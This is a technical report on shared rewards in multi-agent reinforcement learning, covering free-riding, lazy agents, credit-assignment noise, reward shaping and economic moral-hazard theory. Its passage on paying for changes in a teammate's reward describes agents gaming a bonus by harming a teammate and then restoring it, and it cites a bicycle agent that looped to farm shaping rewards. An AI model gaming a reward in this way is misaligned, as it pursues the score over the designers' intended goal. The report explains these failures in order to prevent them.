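# Free-riding and one-sided gains when learning agents share a reward

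## Shared rewards, individual rewards and a two-agent example

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. Researchers have used it to build teams that play video games and, more recently, teams of language models that solve problems together. To encourage cooperation, designers often reward each program for what its teammates earn as well as for what it earns itself, which gives it a reason to help them. But one program may learn to stop contributing because it receives the reward anyway. The team may also earn a high total reward while one member gets almost all of it and another takes the losses.

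### How an agent learns

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary at length. The learning program is an *agent*. It repeatedly observes its environment, picks an action and receives a number called a *reward*. Its *policy* gives the probability of picking each available action in every situation. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to reset, and many algorithms count later rewards a little less than earlier ones. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the return, with only the rewards as feedback, since nobody shows it the correct action.

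A widely used way to do this is the *policy gradient*. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm compares the return that followed with the return it expected from that situation. It then makes the action more likely in that situation if the return was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, write the contribution of a single action as ∇ log π(a | s) · Ψ. The first factor is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make action a more likely in situation s. The second factor, Ψ, sets the size and sign of the move. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm they use, Ψ is the *advantage*, which is the return minus the expected return.

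Suppose an agent usually collects a total reward of 4 from some point in a game to the end. This time it tries an unusual action and collects 7. The advantage is 3, so the action becomes more likely. If the agent had collected 2, the advantage would have been −2 and the action would have become less likely. Subtracting the expected reward does not bias the result, because subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. A constant reward that the agent receives whatever it does therefore has no effect, on average, on which actions it learns to take.

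The simplest way to train several agents is for each to run its own copy of the algorithm and treat the others as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. Another difficulty is that when the reward depends on every agent's actions, each agent receives a single number that doesn't show whose actions produced it. Working out how much of the team's reward each agent's actions caused is the problem of *credit assignment*.

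### Escape Room

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Escape Room, a game small enough to follow by hand. At every step, each agent chooses to stay where it is, go to the lever or go to the door. An agent that pulls the lever gets a reward of −1. If at least M of the N agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10. The best possible total is therefore 10(N − M) − M, which is 17 for five agents with three needed at the lever and 9 for two agents with one needed.

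Mohamed and colleagues use these rules. In the 2020 version, an agent that changed position while too few others were pulling also lost 1. The best two-agent total is 9 in both versions.

In the two-agent game, the *lever agent* receives −1 and the *door agent* receives 10, for a total of 9. The rules treat both agents alike and do not assign the roles, so training determines which agent takes which role. Yang and colleagues classed trained agents as "Cooperators" if their final policy favoured the lever and "Winners" if it favoured the door.

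### Individual rewards and learning rewards

The −1 and the 10 are *individual rewards*, the amounts the environment gives each agent, written r_i for agent i. An agent's *individual return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode, and the *collective return* is the sum of all the agents' individual returns.

The learning algorithm need not use r_i, though. A designer can feed it any number, and the number it uses is the *learning reward*, written u_i. The names for this pair vary between papers. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, separate an "extrinsic" reward from a "subjective" one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes the OpenAI system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, distinguishes a raw individual reward from a final reward and uses the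 letter r for the final one, which is u_i here.

A *shared reward* is a learning reward that includes teammates' individual rewards. Under full sharing, every agent learns from the team total, so their learning rewards are equal. In Escape Room, the lever agent and the door agent both learn from a reward of 9, although the environment gives the lever agent −1 and the door agent 10. Equal learning rewards are compatible with any division of the individual returns. Full sharing also does not compensate the lever agent, as a real transfer of reward would.

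Some tasks give no individual rewards. In the purely cooperative setting that Du and colleagues describe, the environment gives every agent the same reward. Language-model teams can be trained this way. In *s$^3$* (2026), eight independent teams attempt each problem, and the algorithm compares each team's reward with the average of the eight, then assigns the resulting number to every piece of text the team's members wrote. Because teammates have no separate rewards to compare, only their contributions can differ.

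The division of rewards can matter when agents come from different manufacturers or when a population mixes machines with people, the settings that Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) have in mind in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*. An individual return may then stand for something that a particular owner or person gets or goes without. When every agent is software and one designer owns them all, the division sometimes doesn't matter. Someone who only wants apples collected, for example, may not care which program collected them.

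### The forms of sharing

Four formulas cover most of what designers do. The last two columns apply them to the Escape Room payoffs.

| Form | Learning reward of agent i | Lever agent | Door agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | u_i = r_i | −1 | 10 |
| Team total, copied to everyone | u_i = r_1 + … + r_n | 9 | 9 |
| Team total divided by the number of agents | u_i = (r_1 + … + r_n) / n | 4.5 | 4.5 |
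| Own reward plus a share of the teammate's | u_i = r_i + w r_j, here with w = 0.5 | 4 | 9.5 |

The *sharing weight* is w. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 a pair of agents shares fully, and values in between give partial sharing. Dividing the total reward by the number of agents scales every outcome by the same factor, so the best joint behaviour stays the same, but the reward shrinks relative to any fixed-scale term the designer adds, such as a penalty or bonus.

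For two agents, most published formulas reduce to the last row. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use (1 − α)r_i + αr_j, which matches that row up to scale with w = α/(1 − α). They call α = 0.5 fully prosocial and α = 1 selfless, and they are wary of the selfless end, where an agent may learn behaviour that is bad for both itself and the pair. Keeping α at or below 0.5 (w at or below 1) rules out deliberate sacrifices that lower the pair's total reward, because an agent that weighs its partner's gain no more heavily than its own loss accepts the loss only if the partner gains more than it gives up.

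For larger groups, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets each agent keep a share s of its own reward and spreads the rest equally over the other n − 1 agents. Setting s = 1/n gives every agent the team total divided by n. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* mixes each hero's own reward with the average reward of its five-hero team, using a parameter called "team spirit" that runs from 0 to 1. OpenAI ultimately wanted full sharing, but found that lower values gave a less noisy learning signal early in training.

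The same setting can mean very different amounts of sharing in these schemes. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula, one half is full sharing. But a team spirit of one half gives each teammate's reward only a sixth of the weight of the hero's own, because the hero keeps half of its own reward and also gets a fifth of the half that is pooled.

Radke and colleagues add teams, so each agent learns from a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's mean reward and the whole population's mean reward. In some configurations, the population earned over 30% more when agents put part of the weight on their own or their team's reward than when everyone shared all rewards. The experiments cover only two games, but they show that full sharing does not guarantee the largest total reward.

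In this report, *teammate's reward delta* means the change in a teammate's individual reward, as it enters another agent's learning reward. If the door agent's reward rises from 0 to 10, the learning reward of a lever agent with sharing weight 0.5 rises by 5 as a result. The phrase "reward delta" is sometimes used for this, but it has no standard definition. In reinforcement learning, the Greek letter delta also denotes the temporal-difference error, and Mohamed and colleagues use it that way. That error is the gap between an agent's earlier estimate of its future reward and what the next step leads it to expect.

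### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Two larger games recur in the experiments. In both, several agents are on a grid, and each earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats.

In Clean Up, apples grow in a field some distance from a river where waste builds up. The more waste there is in the river, the more slowly apples regrow, and past a certain level none grow at all. In Hughes and colleagues' version, each episode starts just beyond that level, so some agent has to clean the river before any can eat. Cleaning earns no reward. As long as some agents clean, any one agent earns more by staying among the apples, but if they all stay there, none of them earns anything.

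Commons Harvest goes back to *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Agents contribute by leaving apples unpicked rather than by doing unrewarded work. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. The agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole reward for it, but everyone loses the apples that would have grown there later.

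The versions differ enough that totals from different papers are not directly comparable. Mohamed and colleagues mainly run Clean Up with five agents and Commons Harvest with seven, for 1,000 steps an episode, whereas Willis and colleagues run both games with seven agents for 2,000 steps. Agents in Commons Harvest can fire a beam at one another. A hit removes the target from play for 25 steps in the 2017 game, but in the 2026 version it subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's.

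Both games are *social dilemmas*, situations in which agents who each do what is best for themselves all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Willis and colleagues define this precisely with three conditions. First, the group gets more reward when an agent cooperates than when it defects. Second, each agent gets more reward from defecting than from cooperating against at least one behaviour of the others. Third, every agent prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

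Two-agent Escape Room fits the third condition only if cooperation is defined carefully. If cooperating means pulling the lever, two cooperators lose 1 each and nobody leaves, which is worse for both than standing still. Taking turns is the form of cooperation both would prefer, with an average of 4.5 each, but nothing in the rules brings it about.

### Free-riding, laziness and exploitation

*Free-riding* means contributing less than the team optimum requires while still benefiting from others' work, as when an agent in Clean Up stays among the apples although the river needs another cleaner. A free-rider often has a private motive, because the work would reduce its individual reward. A *lazy agent* also contributes little but has no such motive, since it receives the same reward as its teammates. Du and colleagues attribute laziness to credit assignment, because the agent cannot tell what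 its own actions added to the joint reward. *Exploitation* occurs when one agent gains individual reward through behaviour that leaves its partner with a loss or with much less reward. Hughes and colleagues use the word for what defectors do to cooperators, but exploitation can occur without anyone shirking. The optimum in Escape Room requires an agent at the door, so a door agent that collects 10 contributes exactly what the optimum requires. If the same agent takes the door in every episode, its partner gets −1 every time, and extra effort from either of them would not change that.

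## What a teammate's reward change adds to an agent's learning signal

Because a policy gradient compares each return with the expected one, learning depends on differences in the learning reward rather than on its level. For an agent that learns from u_i = r_i + w r_j, the difference between two possible outcomes of the same situation is

Δu_i = Δr_i + w Δr_j

The last term is the teammate's reward delta multiplied by the sharing weight. Agent i may have caused the change in r_j, or the change may have come from something else, such as a different action by the teammate or plain luck. Separating the two gives

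Δu_i = Δr_i + w (Δr_j caused by i) + w (Δr_j from other causes)

The part of a change in r_j that agent i caused is how much r_j changes when agent i's action changes and the teammate's action stays fixed. This amount can depend on what the teammate is doing. If both agents in Escape Room stand still in one round, and in the next round agent i pulls the lever while its teammate goes to the door, r_j rises from 0 to 10. Given that the teammate went to the door, the pull accounts for all 10, because the door would have stayed shut without it. The same pull would have added nothing if the teammate had stood still.

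The policy gradient compares agent i's actions by averaging over these cases, weighted by how often the teammate's current policy produces each one. The lever therefore gets credit for the 10 only as often as the teammate is at the door.

### Reward that the agent causes

When an agent's teammate is at the door in Escape Room, the agent's learning reward is −1 + 10w if it pulls the lever and 0 if it stays still, where w is the weight on the teammate's reward. Pulling is therefore better only if w is above 0.1. Under the 2020 rules, a teammate that walks to a closed door loses 1, so pulling the lever raises the teammate's reward by 11 and the threshold for w falls to about 0.09.

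The same comparison applies to any help that lowers the agent's own reward by c and raises its teammate's by b. The agent's learning reward rises only when w is greater than c/b.

The threshold of 0.1 assumes that the teammate always goes to the door. If it goes there with probability p, pulling is worth −1 + 10wp, so pulling is worthwhile only if w is above 0.1/p. If both agents are untrained and choose at random among staying, pulling and going to the door, p is 1/3 and the threshold rises to 0.3. If the teammate goes to the door less than one time in ten, even full sharing doesn't make pulling worthwhile.

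Besides standing still, the agent could go to the door itself and hope that its teammate pulls. With full sharing and a teammate that acts at random, going to the door is worth about 3.3 to the agent and pulling is worth about 2.3 (leaving out the teammate's own penalty for pulling, which is the same either way). Both agents therefore start by learning to favour the door. Pulling becomes the better choice only when the teammate goes to the door often enough and seldom pulls. These figures are calculated from the payoffs to illustrate the mechanism and were not measured in a trained system.

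Mohamed and colleagues provide a rough experimental counterpart. In their five-agent Escape Room, agents that learned only from their own rewards never learned to pull the lever. Agents that received their teammates' true rewards, weighted heavily, reached an average total of 14.9 out of a possible 17. Agents that estimated their teammates' rewards, with a much lower weight chosen by the tuning procedure, reached only about half the optimum. Mohamed and colleagues explain that pulling the lever still counted as a loss for these agents. The versions with true and estimated rewards differ in more than the weight, so the comparison supports the idea of a threshold but doesn't show where it is.

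### Reward that the agent does not cause

If a teammate earns 6 in every episode regardless of what agent i does, full sharing adds 6 to agent i's reward whether it works or idles. The 6 therefore cancels out of the difference between the rewards for working and idling.

In an invented example, agent i works with probability 0.9 and idles with probability 0.1. In a standard two-action policy, an episode of work pushes the policy towards work by 0.1 times the reward, and an episode of idling pushes it towards idling by 0.9 times the reward, because the policy gradient moves an action's probability further when the action was unlikely. In ten average episodes, the agent works nine times and idles once. An unearned reward of 6 in every episode therefore adds nine pushes of 0.6 towards work, 5.4 in total, and one push of 5.4 towards idling, so the two cancel.

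The cancellation holds for any policy. Call the unearned amount B. Its average contribution to the update in situation s is

Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) · wB = wB ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = wB ∇ 1 = 0

The action probabilities sum to 1 under any policy, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Mohamed and colleagues give the same proof and call a quantity like B a *baseline*. B can vary between episodes, as long as it does not depend on the agent's action.

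That condition covers the rest of the episode as well as the current step. If agent i cleans the river now and its teammate eats more apples 50 steps later, those apples belong to the caused part. The same point limits a result in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020), which uses the cancellation to justify difference rewards. The cancellation is exact for a single step, but over several steps the amount that difference rewards subtract can depend on the agent's earlier actions.

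Unearned reward alone therefore gives an agent no reason to stop working. The simplest condition that does is a penalty for working that only the agent bears. If this penalty is larger than the learning reward the agent's work produces, the agent learns to stop, whether its teammate earned 6 or nothing.

An agent can also lose its reason to work because its contribution makes no difference. If one cleaner already keeps the river clear, a second cleaner adds no apples, so the caused part of the delta is zero. Even a small loss of its own reward from cleaning then favours idling. If the second cleaner hinders the first, the caused part is negative, and the agent learns to keep out of the way even when cleaning doesn't reduce its own reward.

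The choice of algorithm also matters, because the baseline argument applies to policy gradients. *Q-learning* stores an estimated return for each action and updates only the estimate for the action just taken. Suppose a teammate improves while agent i mostly idles. The estimate for idling rises with the teammate's earnings, while the estimate for working stays at its older, lower value until the agent tries working again. Idling can therefore look better than working for a while, even though the teammate would have earned just as much either way.

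### Noise from teammates' rewards

The baseline argument applies to the average update, but an agent learns from a limited number of episodes. In any one batch, the teammate may happen to do well when agent i idles and badly when agent i works. Agent i then becomes slightly more likely to idle, and another batch may have the opposite effect.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this slows learning. Suppose each agent's reward varies independently from episode to episode with a standard deviation σ of 2, and one of agent i's actions is worth 1 more than another. Agent i learns from the total reward of N agents, which has a variance of Nσ² because the variances of independent quantities add. If the agent tries each action n times, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of √(2Nσ²/n). The true difference of 1 equals two standard errors when n = 8Nσ²,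 or 32N.

An agent alone needs 32 trials of each action, while an agent in a team of nine needs 288, even though the action is worth the same in both cases. Subtracting the expected reward doesn't remove the noise that teammates add, because σ already measures variation around the expected reward. Dividing the team total by nine doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference in reward between actions and the noise by the same factor.

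Assuming that rewards are independent underestimates the number of trials an agent needs if team members tend to do well or badly together. If all nine rewards were perfectly correlated, the variance of the total would be N²σ² and the agent would need 2,592 trials.

Lowering the sharing weight w reduces the noise, but it also shrinks the signal about teammates. The table continues the nine-agent example with independent rewards. Agent i adds its own reward to w times each teammate's reward, so the variance of the sum is σ²(1 + 8w²). A gain of 1 in the agent's own reward adds 1 to the sum, while the same gain for a teammate adds w.

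| Sharing weight w | Trials of each action to detect a gain of 1 to the agent itself | Trials of each action to detect a gain of 1 to a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 35 | 3,456 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 384 |
| 1 | 288 | 288 |

An agent learns to earn its own reward faster when little reward is shared. This fits OpenAI's experience with Dota 2, where a low team spirit gave a less noisy signal early in training. Learning to help a teammate takes fewer trials with full sharing. In this example, help is about twelve times as hard to detect with a weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 1.

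Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give a similar rule for the policy gradient itself. When all agents learn from a common reward, the variance of one agent's gradient estimate is roughly

σ²_self + (N − 1) σ²_others

The first term comes from the agent's own random choices and the second from everyone else's. To keep the error constant, the number of episodes in each update has to grow with N. Yang and Liu report confirming this growth in a simulated congestion game. They also argue that methods that try to extract each agent's contribution from the shared return still leave noise that grows with team size.

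Their method avoids the problem by using an engineering model of the whole system, which can describe, for example, an efficient distribution of work in a cluster of servers. Each agent gets an additional signal that depends on whether its own action moved the system towards the efficient state. Under their assumptions, the noise in this signal doesn't grow with N. They report that training converged within ten episodes on average at every size up to 1,500 agents. The method can't be used for the many tasks that have no model of an efficient state.

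A larger group can also weaken the signal itself. In one of the methods that Mohamed and colleagues tested, each agent's advantage is increased or decreased by an average of scores for how well the other agents are doing. In Escape Room, this method reached at least two thirds of the optimum with up to ten agents but earned nothing with twelve. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the decline to the averaging, because with N agents the part of the score that responds to any one agent's action shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1).

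These results don't predict how noisy the learning signal will be in a particular team, because that depends on how much the members' rewards vary and whether they vary together. Researchers have measured both in nine-agent teams of language models.

### Payment for a change from one step to the next

So far, Δ has compared two ways in which the same situation could turn out. A designer might instead take "change" literally and pay agent i for the rise or fall in its teammate's reward between one step and the next. Write r_j(t) for the teammate's reward at step t. If the agent does not discount later rewards, its payments over an episode add up to

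[r_j(1) − r_j(0)] + [r_j(2) − r_j(1)] + … + [r_j(T) − r_j(T − 1)] = r_j(T) − r_j(0)

Every reward in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last levels remain.

The resulting incentive differs from that of ordinary sharing. If a teammate earns 5 at each of ten steps, its total is 50 and the payments for change add up to 0. If it earns 5 at the first and last steps and nothing in between, its total is 10 and the payments again add up to 0. An agent that learns only from these payments has no reason to prefer the first episode, although its teammate earns five times as much in it.

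Rewarding agent i for increases in its teammate's reward without penalizing it for decreases creates a worse problem. A designer may choose this to avoid punishing agent i for its teammate's bad luck. But if agent i can lower its teammate's reward from 5 to 2 and then restore it to 5, it loses nothing for the fall and gains 3 for the recovery. It can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Over 100 steps, 50 cycles earn agent i 150, while the teammate earns 350 instead of the 500 it would have earned otherwise. With a sharing weight w, each cycle earns 3w, and agent i gains overall as long as lowering and restoring the teammate's reward reduces its own reward by less than 3w.

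This example is constructed, but single agents have learned comparable behaviour. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) cites an earlier experiment in which a program learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress towards its goal. The program learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

### Potential-based reward shaping

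*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to a task to make learning faster. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form in 1999 that rules out profitable cycles. The designer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies its valuation of reward for each step of delay.

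Let Φ be the teammate's current reward, recorded as part of the state, and let γ be 0.9. If that reward drops from 5 to 2 and then returns to 5, the first shaping term is 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 and the second is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The second arrives a step later, so it is discounted to 2.25 and the total is −0.95. If the reward stays at 5, each term is −0.5, the second is discounted to −0.45, and the total is again −0.95, so the agent gains nothing by harming its teammate and then repairing the damage.

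The new potential must be multiplied by γ. Without this factor, the discounted total for the drop and recovery would be −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3, compared with 0 for leaving the teammate alone. A temporary rise from 5 to 8 and back would total 0.3, so the agent would gain from an improvement that didn't last.

Over an endless run with γ below 1, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state, because all the other terms cancel. Since the agent cannot change its starting state, every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) builds on this theorem to describe all the reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

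Devlin and Kudenko extended the argument to several agents. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own. When the other agents' policies are fixed, potential-based payments shift all of an agent's returns by the same amount, so its best reply doesn't change. The game therefore keeps the same equilibria, however many agents receive such payments.

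This protection also limits what the payments can achieve. In a single round of Escape Room with selfish rewards, pulling the lever lowers the agent's reward by 1 and brings it no gain, so no equilibrium includes pulling, and a potential-based payment cannot create one that does. The term w r_j does not have the potential-based form, so adding it to the learning reward can create such an equilibrium. When w is above the threshold, pulling the lever becomes the best reply to a teammate at the door.

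After T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), so the total depends on the state in which the episode ends. Suppose the teammate's reward rises from 0 to 10 and the episode ends at once. A simple bonus for the change, weighted by w, gives the lever agent 10w, as ordinary sharing would. To keep the equilibria unchanged, the designer has to give every final state a potential of zero, which cancels the 10w at the end and leaves the agent with its −1.

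Even when the equilibria stay the same, shaping can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two Q-learning agents in a coordination game. The first agent's opening move led either to a safe branch that gave a reward of 9 or to a risky branch. On the risky branch, the agents received 10 if they chose the same action and −10 if they did not. Devlin and Kudenko ran each setting 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each time.

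Without shaping, the agents converged to the best outcome 72% of the time. This rose to 100% when the potential was high in the state that followed matching actions, and fell to 0% when it was high in the state that followed a mismatch. In the second case, the agents settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium, rather than on mismatching, despite the extra reward for it. Another pair of agents received bonuses that were not potential-based, including 30 for entering the mismatched state. That pair learned to mismatch, although mismatching is not an equilibrium of the original game.

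A potential-based reward for a teammate's improvement can therefore help agents find a cooperative equilibrium already in the game, or steer them away from it if the designer chooses the potential badly. The classical guarantee also requires a potential that does not change over time, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A fixed measure such as the amount of waste in the river meets that requirement, but an estimate of the teammate's future reward generally does not, because it shifts as both agents learn.

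## Free-riding when effort costs the agent privately

When an agent bears the whole cost of its effort but others get part of what the effort produces, it does best for itself by working less than the team needs. The standard economic treatment of this problem in human teams is Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Here, *moral hazard* means that an agent can cut its effort without anyone noticing. Pay can depend on the team's total output, which everyone can see, but the total doesn't show who worked less.

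### Two agents who split what they produce

Suppose two agents choose effort levels e₁ and e₂ and together produce e₁ + e₂. Each pays a private cost of e²/2 for its own effort, so every extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If they split the output equally, agent 1's payoff is

(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2

If agent 1 raises its effort slightly, it receives half of the added output and bears a cost of e₁ times the increase in effort. Its payoff is therefore highest at e₁ = 1/2. Agent 2's effort raises agent 1's payoff but doesn't change this choice. Agent 2 faces the same problem, so it also chooses 1/2. Together they produce 1, and each bears an effort cost of 1/8, which leaves a surplus of 0.75.

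If both agents chose an effort of 1, they would produce 2 and each lose 1/2 to effort, leaving a surplus of 1, the most the pair can achieve. Each agent would get 0.5 instead of 0.375. But an agent whose partner works at 1 can get 0.625 by cutting its own effort to 1/2, so the two don't stay at 1.

When n agents split the reward equally, each one's effort falls to 1/n, so total output stays at 1 however many agents join. Ten agents produce a surplus of 0.95, although they could produce 5.

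Effort in this example shrinks but stays above zero because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. It would fall to zero if every unit cost 0.6 and brought the agent only 0.5. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) describes Holmström's result as "universal shirking", which is too strong if it means that nobody works at all.

An unequal split doesn't help either. If agent 1 gets a share s of the output and agent 2 gets the rest, their efforts are s and 1 − s, so they again produce 1 in total. The surplus is highest, at 0.75, when the shares are equal.

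### Why no balanced sharing rule works

Holmström proved that more elaborate rules fail too. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the theorem and its assumptions. A *sharing rule* pays each agent i an amount s_i(x) that depends only on the total output x. The rule balances the budget if the payments add up to x at every level of output. The theorem assumes that each agent cares about its pay minus its own cost of effort. It also assumes that output rises smoothly with everyone's effort, with marginal returns that never increase, and that the cost of effort rises smoothly at a rate that never falls. Finally, the efficient plan must require some work from everyone and leave a positive surplus.

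Under these assumptions, no budget-balanced sharing rule for two or more agents makes the efficient effort levels a Nash equilibrium.

A short argument covers smooth sharing rules. Write v_i for agent i's cost of effort. At the efficient plan, the last bit of effort adds as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂e_i = v_i′(e_i)

At an equilibrium, the agent compares that cost with the part of the extra output it receives:

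s_i′(x) · ∂x/∂e_i = v_i′(e_i)

Both equations can hold only if s_i′(x) = 1 for every agent, so each agent must receive the whole of the last unit produced. With a balanced budget, the agents' portions of that unit add up to 1, so only one agent can receive all of it.

Border points out that this does not rule out payments that jump at some level of output, and gives a longer proof that does. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount ε. Nobody knows who caused the shortfall, so the rule has to cut each agent's pay by enough to deter that agent from causing it. In the two-agent example, an agent saves almost ε by reducing its effort enough to cause the shortfall, so the two agents' combined pay must fall by almost 2ε. But with a balanced budget, total pay falls only as much as output does, which is ε.

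A team can do better if it is willing to leave some of its output undistributed. In Border's example, each agent gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. With two agents, the bonus could be 0.9 each for an output of at least 2. An agent whose partner works at 1 then gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 by working at 1 too. Any lower effort brings no pay, so matching the partner is the best reply. The bonuses add up to 1.8, and the remaining 0.2 goes to neither agent.

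Both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium under this rule, because reaching 2 alone would cost an agent 2 in effort for a bonus of 0.9. The rule makes the efficient plan stable but doesn't guarantee that agents will find it. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) shows that throwing money away generally secures efficient effort only when agents care about average pay and not its variability. When agents are risk-averse, a balanced contract can sometimes reach full efficiency by punishing all but one of them when output is low.

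### Dividing the total and copying it

Pay has to come from somewhere, but a designer can set a learning reward freely and credit both agents with the full output. Agent 1's learning reward is then

u₁ = e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2

Each agent now receives everything its extra effort adds to output, so both choose an effort of 1. Together they produce 2, but the designer credits them with a total of 4. This would be impossible with real money and a balanced budget, but rewards in a simulation don't have to be funded.

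Dividing a reward causes free-riding only if the agent's cost stays outside the division. The table compares three learning rewards for the same task.

| What each agent learns from | Effort, two agents | Surplus, two agents | Effort, n agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal part of the output, minus its own full cost | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1/n |
| The full output, minus its own full cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An equal part of the output minus everyone's costs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

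In the last row, the designer subtracts all costs before dividing, so the division only rescales the reward. A designer who divides the team's reward by n and then subtracts the full cost of each agent's movement or tokens from its share has created the case in the first row, perhaps unintentionally.

The sharing weight w covers the cases between selfish learning and full sharing. If each agent's individual reward r_i is half of the output minus its own cost, and the agent learns from u_i = r_i + w r_j, then its best effort is (1 + w)/2. The teammate's cost drops out because agent i's effort doesn't change it. Selfish agents (w = 0) work at 1/2, agents with a weight of 0.5 work at 0.75, and agents that share fully (w = 1) work at 1.

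The theorem applies again when the rewards stand for something scarce. For example, if each agent's score determines how much of the team's earnings its owner receives, the designer can't hand out the same earnings twice.

### Predators that divide a kill

Zhao, Tang and colleagues, in *Sharing is Not Needed*, tested reward division in a simulated hunt to see whether sharing meat could explain why animals such as chimpanzees hunt together. Several predators, each learning its own policy, chased one prey around obstacles. Each bite had a 20% chance of killing the prey, and only a kill brought a reward. Each predator also received a penalty proportional to the force it used to move, however the group divided the kill.

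The reward for a kill was constant, and a "selfish index" s set how the predators divided it. Each predator's portion was proportional to

(d_i + 1 − k)^(−s)

where d_i is its distance from the kill and k is the smallest possible distance between two agents. At s = 0, all predators got equal portions. At s = 10,000, the nearest predator got practically everything. Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of s and trained each group for 60,000 episodes of 75 steps.

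Predators killed more prey when they divided the reward more selfishly. Kills by selfish predators rose in proportion to group size, while kills by predators that divided equally stayed flat or fell. Even a small cost made the equal dividers nearly stop moving, and they earned nothing once the cost ratio reached 0.01. Selfish predators kept hunting at the highest cost in the experiment. The 1/n calculation predicts this difference, since a predator in a group of six that divides equally bears the full cost of its own running but gets a sixth of the kill.

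Zhao and colleagues then took selfish predators that already hunted well and trained them for another 60,000 episodes. Those that switched to equal division killed significantly fewer prey afterwards. They conclude that coordinated hunting is not an equilibrium under sharing, and suggest free-riding as a possible reason. But the decline also appeared when movement carried no penalty, so predators had none to avoid by hunting less. A weaker or noisier learning signal could have degraded the policy in that case, even if no agent would have gained by hunting less.

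The experiment never gave every predator the full reward for a kill, so the paper's title goes beyond what was tested. The experiment also counted kills without subtracting the effort of chasing. Selfish predators gain from arriving before the others, which doesn't benefit the group, so some of their extra effort may have been wasted.

### Free-riding with a fully copied reward

Giving each agent the full reward doesn't always lead agents to divide the work. If one agent's work is enough, the other can leave everything to it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study games in which each agent receives the full shared reward minus its own private cost. They define the degree of free-riding, δ, as the difference between the two agents' expected costs.

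In their example, both agents receive 1 if at least one of them collaborates, and collaborating costs 0.4. An agent whose partner collaborates gets 1 by doing nothing and 0.6 by joining in. If its partner does nothing, it gets 0.6 by collaborating and 0 otherwise. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one agent works and the other idles, with a cost gap of 0.4. In a third, symmetric equilibrium, both agents collaborate with probability 0.6, which makes collaborating and idling equally good replies. (Qu and colleagues also give agents a small incentive to act randomly, which shifts these numbers slightly.)

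The idle agent is a free-rider by this definition, but the team optimum doesn't require it to do more. The two payoffs add up to 1.6 with one worker, but would add up to only 1.2 if both agents always collaborated. A cost gap in this game therefore suggests that the work is one-sided, not that the team is losing reward.

One-sided work becomes a problem when an agent has to work with someone new. An idler that meets another idler gets nothing. Qu and colleagues' remedy is *strategic risk aversion*, which makes each agent prepare for a partner that behaves worse than its current one. The agent maximises

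min over p of [ U_i(x_i, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, x_j) ]

Here x_i is the agent's own policy, x_j is its partner's actual policy and p is an imagined partner policy chosen to hurt the agent. The KL term measures how far p departs from x_j. When the risk aversion τ is small, departures are penalized heavily and p stays close to x_j, while a large τ allows p to be almost any bad behaviour.

An idler that relies on its partner has a lot to lose if the partner stops working, whereas a worker is already covered. As τ rises in the example, the two one-sided equilibria move towards the symmetric one and eventually merge with it. Qu and colleagues prove a more general bound for two agents in symmetric roles with a finite number of actions. If

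τ > C/δ²

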